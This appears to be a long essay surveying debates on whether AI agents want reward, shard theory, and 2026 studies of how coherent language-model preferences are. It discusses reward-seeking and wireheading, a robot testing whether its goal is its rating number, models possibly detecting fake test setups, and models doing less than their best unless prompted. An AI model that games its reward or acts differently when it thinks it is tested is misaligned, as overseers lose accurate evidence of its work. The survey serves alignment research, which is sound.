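Writers on AI first took up this debate to work out what an AI should do for people. If people ultimately wanted only to feel happy, a powerful AI could give them everything they want by drugging them. In 2007 Yudkowsky argued against reducing all values to happiness in a series of essays, including *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. A futurist had predicted that pills would one day replace the joy of scientific discovery with something better. Yudkowsky replied that he wouldn't take them, because he wanted to make discoveries, not just feel as if he had. He granted that he values happiness and that most of his choices affect it. But to justify that reduction, one would have to show that nothing else ever counts in a decision. If he takes a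 painkiller while writing an essay, he ends up in less pain, but he may have taken it mainly to finish the essay.

Butlin (2021), in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, considers a more technical version of the same proposal. An AI could try to learn a person's reward function, the innate tendency to treat things such as food, company and injury as good or bad for the purpose of learning. People learn to value books or particular friends on this basis. Butlin thinks a life with high reward could be good in many ways, since progress in learning may itself be rewarding. But if pleasure is the reward, and not only a signal of it, life in something like Nozick's machine would get a high score. People may also have several reward functions, or none.

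The analogy can also run from people to machines. Reward trains an AI somewhat as pleasure trains a child, so if people ultimately want pleasure, we might expect the AI to want reward. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, asks whether one thing can be both the signal an agent learns from and what the agent aims at. If the signals from food, sex and injury are what people aim at, then love and science are only ways to trigger them, and the best possible life is pressing a button that produces them directly. If reward instead consists in achieving one's final goals, such as proving a theorem, we can't use it to explain how anyone learned those goals.

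De Font-Reaulx's solution separates the two roles by comparing reward with vision. Light on the retina helps the brain estimate how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree, not the retina. In the same way, a reward signal is evidence about a further quantity, "basic value", which the mind tries to estimate and pursue. Such an agent has no reason to wirehead, because a signal it has manufactured is like an optical illusion it knows about. It can still go wrong if the signal consistently misleads it, for example if sweetness always registers as good when healthy food is what has basic value.

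This proposal shows that an agent can reject hedonism and still pursue a single quantity, because de Font-Reaulx holds that every motive aims at basic value. The proposal also depends on what the agent takes reward to be evidence of. De Font-Reaulx's agent already assumes that reward is evidence of something other than the signal itself. Cohen's office robot also treats its ratings as evidence, but it considers the possibility that its goal is the number in the terminal, and the result of its experiment favours that hypothesis.

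The logical objections to egoism apply equally to machines. Suppose an AI has curing malaria as its only final aim. It acts on its own goal and succeeds when that goal is satisfied, but the goal is for people to be free of malaria. If its internal value estimate rises every time a patient recovers, that doesn't show that it wants a high estimate, just as the coal a liner burns doesn't show that the purpose of the voyage is to burn coal. If it learned to care about patients through reward, that explains where the goal came from, not what the goal is. Saying that a robot seeks reward both when it presses its reward button and when it cleans around the button repeats the egoist's mistake of calling a soldier selfish whether he falls on a grenade or runs away.

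The egoist's reply to Butler also applies to AI. An AI that wants reward also needs to want other things as means to it, so its pursuit of a clean floor doesn't show that it wants one for its own sake. The logical objections refute an argument that every AI must want reward, but they can't show that a particular AI doesn't want it. Showing that requires evidence like what Højmark and colleagues collected when they changed what models believed about their graders.

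An AI could also be selfish in the everyday sense without wanting reward. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes predicts that a proposed kind of reward-trained agent would cooperate with people only when that served its own interests. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he argues that an agent that plans ahead is generally not trying to maximize its reward signal. He compares it to an agent with desires and a little demon that keeps changing them. These claims are compatible because the desires that training produces might not include any concern for people, whether or not they include a desire for reward.

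The evidence from human beings is much harder to transfer. Batson's students had evolved social instincts and had grown up among other people, so their willingness to take Elaine's shocks is weak evidence about a language model. The same is true of people's reluctance to enter Nozick's machine. Sober and Wilson's argument depends on what evolution selected for, and applying it to training can favor either a desire for reward or a desire for something else. If training always rewards clean floors, wanting clean floors is more reliable than wanting reward, because the agent needs no beliefs about its grader. But across many tasks with different standards, an agent that wants reward and understands its graders well may earn more reward than one with any fixed set of other desires.

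Batson's method is more useful for studying AI than his results. He gave people an easy way to get what a selfish person would want, and checked whether they still helped. The equivalent test for an AI would offer it a way to get the reward without doing the task. As with the students who expected severe pain, we would also need to vary how hard the task is, because an agent that skips a very hard task may still care about doing it.

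## Agents with several learned drives

According to shard theory, training with reward tends to produce agents with many drives that compete for control of their actions, much as Batson's students may have been torn between concern for someone else and a wish to avoid pain. The AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed the theory in 2022 to explain human values, and they think it may also describe AI systems.

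### How reward could create several drives

Shard theory builds on Turner's argument that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was working, gives the example of someone who sees her friend smile. The smile activates her brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. If this happens often enough, she develops a "friendship shard". A shard is a learned drive that influences decisions in some contexts and not others, most strongly in situations like those where reward built it.

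Lawrence Chan (LawrenceC) summarized shard theory in nine claims in December 2022. The standard example is a baby who gets a reward whenever she tastes sugar. At first she learns only to grab juice that she can see. As she learns how the world works, she comes to want juice itself, not the taste or the reward. Shards influence her actions by "bidding", which means that each one pushes her towards the kinds of plan that led to juice, or to company, in the past. Most shards can't plan for themselves and may be little more than reflexes, so the theory doesn't describe a committee of small maximizers.

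In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope added that values also affect which plans come to mind. Someone wondering how to get a person's mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters rescuing her, not of an explosion that throws her body clear. A utility function that only ranks finished plans would not capture this effect.

To see how bidding differs from pursuing a single goal, suppose a hospital robot has earned reward for delivering medicine on the wards and for guiding lost visitors in the lobby. It now has a drive for each. Medicine in its tray adds 2 to the bid for delivering, and being on a ward adds 1. A lost visitor adds 2 to the bid for guiding, and being in the lobby adds 1. If the robot meets a lost visitor while it is carrying medicine, the bids are:

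| | Deliver the medicine | Guide the visitor |
|---|---|---|
| On a ward | 3 | 2 |
| In the lobby | 2 | 3 |

The robot delivers the medicine first on a ward and guides the visitor first in the lobby, even if the medicine is equally urgent in both places. A robot that assigned fixed values to delivering medicine promptly and to guiding visitors would make the same choice in both places if the consequences were the same. Pope and Turner similarly explain why most people would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, while few would donate the price of the shoes to save a child far away.

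Shard theory also predicts that some drives will lead an agent to keep others from becoming active. In one of Chan's examples, a drive for health leads someone to avoid the candy store, where her drive for candy would take over. Someone with one stable ranking of health and candy wouldn't need to avoid the store, since she could walk in and buy nothing.

### Is the theory specific enough to test?

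These predictions are useful only if we can identify an agent's shards before we see what it does. Chan found no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding the shards in an agent. The theory also doesn't specify how much weight each shard gets or how the planner combines their bids, so it is easy to invent shards to fit any behaviour. Pope and Turner invented the claim that people become timid when surrounded by tall sunflowers as an example of what their theory should rule out, since nothing in people's past would have reinforced such timidity. But one reader suggested that people could learn to be timid when they are out in nature and come to see sunflowers as a symbol of nature.

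Chan also points out that we can divide almost any agent's behaviour into fragments that apply in different situations, even if the agent is a perfectly rational maximizer. Shard theory then fits nearly every policy, which is also the problem with the claim that an agent's choices maximize some number. To avoid this, shard theory must include the claim that the fragments are about different things, such as juice and company, and that we can find them separately inside the agent. David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, describes the aim as explaining how the rewards an agent receives relate to the values it learns. A successful version should therefore also let us predict an agent's drives from its training.

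### A network that learned to find cheese

Chan suggested looking for shards in small networks such as those that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), from a project Turner supervised, examined one of them. The network takes a picture of a maze as input and outputs a move. In training, it received a reward of 10 for reaching some cheese, which was always within the 5-by-5 squares at the top right. Heading for the cheese therefore worked about as well as heading for the top-right corner.

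The researchers then put the cheese anywhere in the maze and looked at the square where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner split. In about 5,000 mazes, the network went on to reach the cheese 71.4 percent of the time, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model was right 82.4 percent of the time using only the distance from the cheese to that square, measured in two ways, and the distance from the cheese to the corner. It made over a third fewer errors than always guessing "cheese", so the network's choice depends partly on the layout of the maze.

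An agent that valued everything on a single scale would also choose the cheese when it was close, if it valued both the cheese and the corner and preferred to get things sooner. But such an agent should care about walking distance, and Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the network's choice even after they accounted for walking distance. Cheese just behind a wall seems to attract the network even if the way around is long. We would expect this from a drive that becomes active when cheese is nearby in the picture, although a network that was bad at judging routes might behave the same way.

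About halfway through the network, the team also examined 128 grids of numbers, called channels, each a rough map of the maze. In 11 of them, high values marked the location of the cheese. To test whether these 11 channels affected the network's moves, the team replaced their contents with values from another maze. The network's preferred move at the splitting point changed in 11 percent of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 percent when it was somewhere else.

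The researchers could often redirect the network by changing just one of the 32,768 numbers in these grids. When they set one value in a cheese-tracking channel to 5.5, the network often went to the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 cheese-tracking channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

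The best evidence for separate drives is that the researchers could change the two goals independently. They recorded how the network's activity changed when they added cheese to a maze, then subtracted this difference while the network was running. This made the network much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding a similar difference for the corner made it more likely to go there, and making both edits at once had both effects. But adding the cheese difference didn't make the network more likely to go for the cheese, and subtracting the corner difference didn't make it less likely to go to the corner.

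This experiment shows that training with a single reward can leave a network with more than one goal, but it is much weaker evidence about today's language models. The network has 3.5 million parameters, less than a hundred-thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B, and it had to learn only one kind of task. It also chooses each move from a single picture, so it can't detect a conflict between its goals and reason about how to resolve it.

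Similar edits work in much larger systems. Mini and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers steered language models by adding numbers to their internal activity, and Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5's behaviour by suppressing the model's representations of its grader. These results show that one part of a large model's internal activity can influence its choices, but not how many drives the model has or whether it compares them all on a single scale.

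### One learner for each need

The maze network picked up a second goal by accident, but in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues deliberately built an agent with several drives to test whether it would learn better than an agent with one reward.

The agents lived on a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. An agent could see only the squares around it and its four internal levels, which we can think of as food, water, warmth and salt. Each level started at 0.5 and had a target of 5. It rose when the agent stood where that resource was plentiful, and fell by 0.004 at every step. An agent that stayed in one good spot would therefore slowly run out of the other resources. Each agent had only one life, lasting 30,000 steps, and had to learn during it.

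The single-learner agent earned reward by reducing one overall measure of need,

D = √(g₁⁴ + g₂⁴ + g₃⁴ + g₄⁴)

where each g is the gap between a level and its target. The modular agent had four smaller learners, each of which earned reward only for reducing its own g². For every possible move, each learner forecast its own future reward. The agent added up the four forecasts and took the move with the highest total. Both agents had about 1.09 million parameters.

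The single learner did well only after a long period of random moves at the start. The modular agent matched or beat the best single learners with almost no random moves, and it reached stable levels sooner. Halfway through some runs, the researchers froze one internal level at 20, far above anything the agent had seen. The modular agent kept its other three levels steady, while the single learner lost control of them and didn't clearly recover.

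Dulberg and colleagues think the modular agent explores without being programmed to because each learner's need takes the agent to places the other learners can learn from. When the agent looks for water, the food learner gets experience of places that the search for food would never have led to. Each learner also has less to learn and should be less sensitive to changes that don't affect its own need. A longer study by the same group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), found that modular agents also did better in changing environments and as the number of needs grew, and gave similar reasons.

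The formula for D suggests another explanation for the result with the frozen level. Suppose the food gap shrinks from 3 to 2 while all other needs are met. The single learner earns √81 − √16 = 5 in total, and the food learner in the modular agent also earns 5. Now freeze another level at 20, which is 15 away from its target. For the same improvement, the single learner earns only

√(15⁴ + 81) − √(15⁴ + 16) ≈ 0.14

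while the food learner still earns 5. The frozen level almost drowns out the reward for everything else. Some of the single learner's trouble may therefore come from this way of combining needs, and a different formula might have helped.

The modular agent also ranks actions on a single scale. It adds up its learners' forecasts for each action and, apart from occasional random moves, takes the action with the highest total. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of the field, describes the learners as competing when the agent selects an action, but the agent settles that competition with this sum. The experiment shows that learning about needs separately can be useful, even if the agent combines them on one scale when it acts.

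Adding up the forecasts can also go wrong, because each learner makes its forecast as if it will control every later move. Suppose an agent stands at a junction with food, water and warmth each one step away in different directions. Each is worth 10 on arrival, and each step of delay multiplies the value by 0.9. If the agent goes to the food, the food learner forecasts 10. The other two learners each forecast 8.1, because turning back delays arrival by two steps, so the total is 26.2. If the agent stays put, all three learners forecast 9, because arrival is delayed by only one step, so the total is 27. The agent therefore stays put, faces the same choice again, and never gets anything. Dulberg's agents did better than this in practice, but Dulberg and colleagues acknowledge that separate drives need some way to coordinate, and suggest adding another learner that adjusts their weights.

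### Would the drives merge?

An agent stuck at this junction would do better if its drives coordinated. Yudkowsky and others go much further and expect a capable agent that can reflect on itself to turn its drives into one fixed utility function. If they are right, shard theory might describe AI systems early in their development but not the ones that matter most for safety.

The blogger nostalgebraist questioned this in a 2022 post, *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*. The post describes a mind with a "wrapper", an outermost process that aims at one unchanging goal and decides when to use each of the mind's abilities. The wrapper doesn't provide those abilities, since wanting paperclips doesn't make an agent good at chess. People have no wrapper and often welcome changes in their goals, but they still became far more capable than other apes. An agent that already has a fixed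 goal will want to protect it, but this doesn't explain how the agent got that goal.

Rob Bensinger replied to the post with what he took to be Yudkowsky's view. On this view, goals start out unstable, but training or the agent's changes to itself make them more stable, because an agent with stable goals is better at steering the future. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, doesn't assume that AI starts with a wrapper either. In *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all”*, he predicts that the first artificial minds will be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess". The disagreement with shard theory is therefore mostly about what such minds will become.

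### Why would drives bargain?

Drives that interfere with each other waste resources, which gives the agent a reason to coordinate them. But the agent at the junction could solve its problem by visiting each place in turn, without a utility function that covers every possible situation.

Most shards also can't bargain. Unlike the members of Wentworth and Lorell's committee, a drive that becomes active only when cheese is nearby can't agree to anything while the cheese is out of sight. Bargaining requires a planner that can represent all the drives, including inactive ones, and make the agent stick to a deal. A capable AI might well have such a planner, but the planner could then strongly influence the terms of the deal.

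Training might also merge the drives without bargaining. *In defense of wrapper minds* argues that if training rewards the same thing across a wide enough range of environments, pursuing any other goal will sometimes lower the reward, so training will gradually remove that goal. A commenter replied that a highly competent agent could still come out of such training with a different goal, and that an argument about what an agent cares about doesn't show that it has a wrapper. The maze network shows how a different goal can survive training. Its habit of heading for the corner lowered its reward little, because the cheese was always nearby. Training on a wider range of mazes would probably have weakened that goal, but the reward creates no pressure to remove a drive that never lowers it.

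### Why would they settle once and for all?

A deal between drives reflects their strengths when they make it. Further learning could change those strengths, so both drives can benefit from locking in a deal early. Suppose two equally strong drives share a budget, and each drive's satisfaction is the square root of its share. If they fix an equal split now, each gets a satisfaction of √0.5 ≈ 0.71. If they wait, and each is equally likely to end up with 80 or 20 percent of the budget, each has an expected satisfaction of only ½√0.8 + ½√0.2 ≈ 0.67.

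Two drives don't always gain by settling on a deal early. If each drive's satisfaction is proportional to its share, neither gains, and a drive that expects to become stronger would rather wait. An agent that expects to learn something important about its values also has a reason to keep the deal open.

A fixed utility function can still leave room for learning. In the discussion of a second post, nostalgebraist's *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022), Charlie Steiner pointed out that anyone who wants an agent's aims to develop can write that development into a fixed goal. This makes the prediction that an agent would settle on one utility function more plausible but less informative, since the agent might go on changing its mind for centuries.

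Vladimir Nesov argued in the same discussion that agents without wrappers would eventually build or become agents with them, because agents with wrappers are best at achieving goals and anything else would waste most of the universe's resources. Turner asked what process would push agents in this direction, and said that nobody had observed trained networks with a single goal that is active in every context. His objection is reasonable about training, but Nesov's argument also covers agents that deliberately design their successors, and the networks studied so far provide little evidence about such agents.

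### Which drives would be part of the deal?

Pope thinks a utility function for people would look like "a negotiated equilibrium" across all their values, not like a single narrow goal. This fits with Harsanyi's weighted sum, although Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. Pope's picture assumes that every value influences the equilibrium.

Some drives may lose their influence before that point. Chan describes how shards that can plan might take over by steering the agent away from situations that activate their rivals, which would then stop receiving reinforcement. In a toy version with two shards, the agent follows each with a probability proportional to e raised to that shard's strength. If they start equally strong, each controls the agent half the time. If reinforcement then adds 3 to the planning shard's strength and nothing to the other's, the other's share falls to 1 /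 (1 + e³), or about 5 percent. Chan considers it equally possible that shards would merge and reconcile.

Soares adds that the outcome of reflection can depend heavily on how an agent resolves its conflicts. Many people couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one by one, but could still drop a nuclear bomb. After thinking about this, someone might decide to care more about people she can't see, or less about people she can. The drive that feels strongest beforehand may also lose. For example, a faint unease about mocking one's opponents can eventually outweigh the pleasure of doing it. So even if training gives an AI some concern for people, we can't assume this concern would survive reflection.

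It also wouldn't be enough for an AI to keep changing its goals. nostalgebraist hopes that an AI without a wrapper might be open to persuasion, as people are. Donald Hobson objected that most agents with changeable goals wouldn't be open to persuasion in any useful way. His example is a paperclip maximizer that switches to staples if it ever sees a walrus wearing a hat.

Another commenter, interstice, suggested that many minds could bargain with each other and together act like a single maximizer, even if none of them has a wrapper. If an AI's drives reached such an equilibrium, a single utility function could predict its choices even though it still had many drives. Physicists can similarly describe the same motion either moment by moment, with Newton's laws, or as the path that makes a single quantity, the action, stationary. We could look for signs that an AI's drives have merged in its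 behaviour alone, for example by testing whether the choices of more capable language models fit one ranking better than those of weaker models.

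## Whether language models' choices follow one ranking

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025), a study of 23 language models, found that the choices of more capable models fit a single ranking better than those of less capable models. It is still the strongest evidence that such models rank outcomes on one scale.

### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

The researchers used 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which outcome it would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. They also asked each question with the options swapped, because the order can affect the answer.

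A model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question, so the team fitted a utility function with noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x). The chance that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, is 0.5 at zero and rises towards 1. If the parrot averages 1, the property right averages 0 and both have a spread of 1, the model picks the parrot with probability Φ(1/√2) ≈ 0.76. When this formula predicts a model's choices well, the model behaves as if it had one ranking and wavered a little around it.

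Larger models gave more decisive answers, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. They also had fewer circular preferences. In randomly drawn sets of three outcomes, the chance of a cycle fell below 1 percent for the largest models, compared with 25 percent for answers chosen by coin toss. More capable models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires. When the team asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

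GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny any such preference if asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have developed value systems that their developers didn't choose.

The models clearly don't answer these questions at random, but a single ranking can fit their choices very well without telling us much about the close ones. Suppose the 500 outcomes fall into five groups of 100, with disasters at the bottom and cures for diseases at the top. A model always picks the outcome from the better group, and picks at random if both come from the same group. The best single ranking would still predict about 90 percent of its choices. A cycle among three outcomes is possible only when all three come from the same group, and then it happens a quarter of the time, so the overall chance is just under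 1 percent. The larger models were more decisive, so they probably weren't picking at random between similar outcomes. But we would need to look at those choices separately to know whether they follow a single ranking too.

A ranking that fits a model's questionnaire answers might also have no effect on how hard the model works, or might change when the model is given a task. Several studies from 2026 examined these possibilities and how well the rankings fit.

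### One noisy ranking or several consistent ones

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether noise explains the remaining inconsistencies. They gave seven open models four tasks with 50 items each. The models had to say which of two jokes is funnier, which of two cities has more people, which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. Each model compared every pair, in four wordings and both orders.

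If a single noisy ranking explains a model's choices, they should satisfy a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. For example, a model that picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time should pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. This is because the gap in utility between A and C is wider than the gap between B and C, and noise is less likely to reverse a choice across a wider gap.

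In nearly every combination of model and task, the violations of this condition were larger than noise could explain. They remained when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But when choosing between the athlete and the old woman, it strongly preferred to sacrifice the woman.

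The argument about gaps depends on every item having the same amount of noise. Mazeika and colleagues let the noise vary, so a single ranking can violate the condition. Suppose A has an average utility of 2 and a spread of 3, while B and C have averages of 1 and 0 and spreads of 0.5. By the formula above, A beats B 63 percent of the time, B beats C 92 percent of the time, and A beats C only 74 percent of the time. Some of the violations might therefore be compatible with the earlier study's model. GPT-OSS 20B's cycle is harder to reconcile with that model, because the outcome with the higher average wins more than half the time whatever the spreads are.

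Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several rankings, each consistent, and uses one of them each time it answers. This can produce cycles. Suppose a model uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often. Then it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times out of three. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox in elections in the eighteenth century.

Their statistical model looks for up to five rankings and estimates how often the language model uses each one. It also allows for answers that are simply random. Since a model may use some rankings much more than others, the researchers report an effective number of rankings,

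exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ)

where πₖ is the share of choices that come from ranking k. For comparison, they also analysed people's answers to the moral dilemmas. These split into three rankings with shares of 59, 26 and 15 percent, which gives an effective number of about 2.6. The most common one spares children and pregnant women, while the next spares doctors and executives at their expense.

| Effective number of rankings | Moral dilemmas | City populations |
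|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| People | 2.6 | – |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 3.0 |

DeepSeek's figure of 4.9 is close to the maximum of five, and the method became less reliable at five rankings in tests on artificial data, so the figure is best read as "many". The human figure combines many people's answers, and each person may have only one ranking. The number of rankings also depends on the task. Gemma 4 31B has one ranking for moral dilemmas but about three for jokes.

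A model can have several rankings without having several sets of values. Four of the seven models had more than one ranking of cities by population, although only one order is correct. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, presumably because it is confused about Denver's population. The method also can't distinguish separate rankings from errors that are correlated across items. Still, a mixture of rankings usually predicted new comparisons at least as well as a single ranking did, and its advantage was largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives.

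### Making one option slightly better

Another way to test for a single ranking is to improve one of the options. If a model prefers a pet parrot to some other gift, it should also prefer a healthier parrot to that gift. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 outcomes from Mazeika's set and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, giving seven versions ordered from worst to best. They had models compare every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A consistent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one.

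When models compared two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97 percent of the time. But when comparing the steps with an outside outcome, they passed the test in only 60 percent of cases. In the rest, at least one improvement made the model less likely to choose the ladder outcome. In an example from MINT, the researchers' laboratory, GLM-4.5 chose between saving one alligator and different levels of human happiness. At two points on the ladder, offering more happiness made the model less likely to choose it.

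Gaps in the models' rankings can't explain these reversals. A gap might keep a small improvement from changing the win rate, but a flat win rate passes the test. A model can therefore also score well by barely responding to the improvements. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80 percent, but its average win rate hardly changed between the bottom of the ladder and the top.

The test is also very strict, since a fall in win rate from 50 to 48 percent at one step counts as a failure even though it creates no cycle. Most of the win rates followed a clear trend, and an outcome's position on its ladder helped predict choices the researchers held out. So the models do respond to improvements, but unreliably from one step to the next.

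The results are a bigger problem for the claim that consistency grows with size. These are the pass rates for three sizes of GPT-5.4:

| | Answers at once | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25% | 58% |
| Mini | 54% | 74% |
| Standard (largest) | 41% | 59% |

The middle model was the most consistent in both columns, and reasoning improved the smallest model's consistency more than extra size did. But the effect of size is hard to isolate because developers often train small models to imitate larger ones.

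Models' judgments about money are inconsistent too. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person's tastes. In separate questions, the models estimated the most this person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room, and the price change that would make the person indifferent between two offers. If someone would pay $300 for one flight and $240 for another, and both have the same listed price, that price change should be $60. No single set of dollar values could reproduce the models' answers. But the models were estimating someone else's preferences, so this is only indirect evidence about their own.

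### Offering a preferred outcome as a prize

People often work harder for things they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do the same. For seven models, they first fitted rankings of outcomes such as saving a certain number of people from a particular country, saving animals, or adopting a policy. These rankings predicted 94 percent of the choices not used to fit them.

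Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In one version, this outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other, it came from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which of the two entries was better without knowing the prize. The researchers used the same method to test other changes to the prompt:

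| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won |
|---|---|
| A prize the model prefers, instead of one it doesn't | 51.2% |
| An added instruction to try as hard as possible | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" instead of "a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| A harmful prize, instead of no prize | 40.5% |

The preferred prize had no clear effect, since 51.2 percent is within the margin of error of 50. A plain instruction to try hard improved the models' work, so they weren't already doing their best. Harmful prizes, such as funding for bioweapons research, made the work worse, so the models weren't ignoring the prizes altogether. Even a prize of saving 1,000 lives didn't lead to better entries than a prompt with no prize. A bigger difference in utility between two prizes didn't reliably help either, and letting the models reason before they wrote an essay made no difference.

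A reader of *Do LLMs have desires*, an informal account of the study, suggested that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. Ackerman replied that harmful prizes offered in the same kind of prompt did affect the models' work, and that their written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. This reply is reasonable but doesn't settle the question, because developers train models to avoid helping with bioweapons, and that training might affect a model's writing even if the model treats the sponsor as fictional.

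A model that doesn't work harder for a prize could still have preferences. Developers train models to write well for every user, so a model might take equal care whatever is at stake. A reward-seeker would also ignore the prize, because which cause the sponsor chooses doesn't affect how a grader scores the essay. The experiment is therefore evidence that the rankings from questionnaires don't drive the models' work, but some other goal could still drive it.

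These rankings may matter more when a model chooses between the outcomes themselves. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused. The effects on task performance were mixed or absent, which fits with Zhou and Ackerman's result.

### The same choice in a different job

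Mazeika and colleagues checked that their results held under rewording, translation and the addition of unrelated text. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) instead changed the task the model was doing when it chose. Five models compared 50 outcomes in a plain questionnaire, and again while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script.

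The overall order hardly changed between contexts. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean identical orders. But 61 percent of outcomes had significantly different ranks in at least two contexts. Much of the disagreement was about similar outcomes, such as saving lives in different parts of the world. As with the five groups of outcomes, rankings can agree about broad categories but differ within them.

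Some of these changes affect conclusions about safety. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. When it worked on the video script, it did so for two regions, and in the other three contexts it did so for none. A researcher who used only the plain questionnaire would have missed this.

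Exchange rates also changed with context. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was about 2.5 times the lowest. The typical difference between any two contexts was smaller, a factor of about 1.55. Random variation would account for some of this, but a related experiment suggests that context also has an effect. When Llama 3.3 70B ranked countries by traits such as beauty and democracy, changing the context made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons, rewording the prompt in 3 of 30, and changing the randomness of the model's answers in 8 of 150.

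Shard theory would predict something like this, because different drives should be active in different contexts. But a model with one stable ranking might also answer differently if it thinks a Reddit post should express what Reddit users think, just as a speechwriter can write for two rival candidates without changing her own views. Trhlik and colleagues didn't try to separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in what it thinks the user expects.

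Context also matters in simple games about dividing money. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), a team from the Federal Reserve, found that most models favoured equal splits more strongly than people do in similar experiments. When the researchers hid the social side of the situation, the models moved towards maximizing the payoff.

Consistency in a questionnaire, stability across contexts and the power to motivate are separate properties of a ranking. One person might rank charities in the same order whenever anyone asks her but never give to any of them, while another might work hard for whatever cause her current employer supports. To argue that an AI will pursue its favourite outcome wherever developers deploy it, we need evidence that its ranking has all three properties. There is good evidence that models' rankings are broadly consistent, but close choices are often inconsistent and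 depend on context, and there is little evidence that the rankings make models try harder.

None of this supports claim 4, that the agent wants the number itself. The models in these studies ranked parrots, policies and human lives, and the researchers calculated the utilities afterwards.

### Mistakes that vary and mistakes that repeat

The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that people who fear a paperclip maximizer assume that a superintelligent AI would be "supercoherent", meaning that all its behaviour would serve one goal. People are the most intelligent animals, yet they are often inconsistent and self-defeating ("a hot mess", in Sohl-Dickstein's phrase), so more intelligent AI might be too.

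Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study that Sohl-Dickstein worked on, tested this by asking models the same questions many times. They divided each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has an average squared error of 4, all of it bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it is variance, because its average answer is correct. The researchers call variance's share of that error "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

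The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on scientific and general knowledge, coding tasks, and questions about AI safety. When models reasoned for longer or took more actions, variance made up more of their error. This is partly because models spend longer on harder questions. But when the researchers compared longer and shorter answers to the same question, variance still made up more of the error in the longer ones, although both were about equally accurate.

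The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As the models grew, variance made up a smaller share of their errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions its share stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. The team also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves in steps towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target before they learned to reach it consistently.

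Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Averaging several answers reduces the variance, but an AI that acts in the world often can't undo a mistake and try again.

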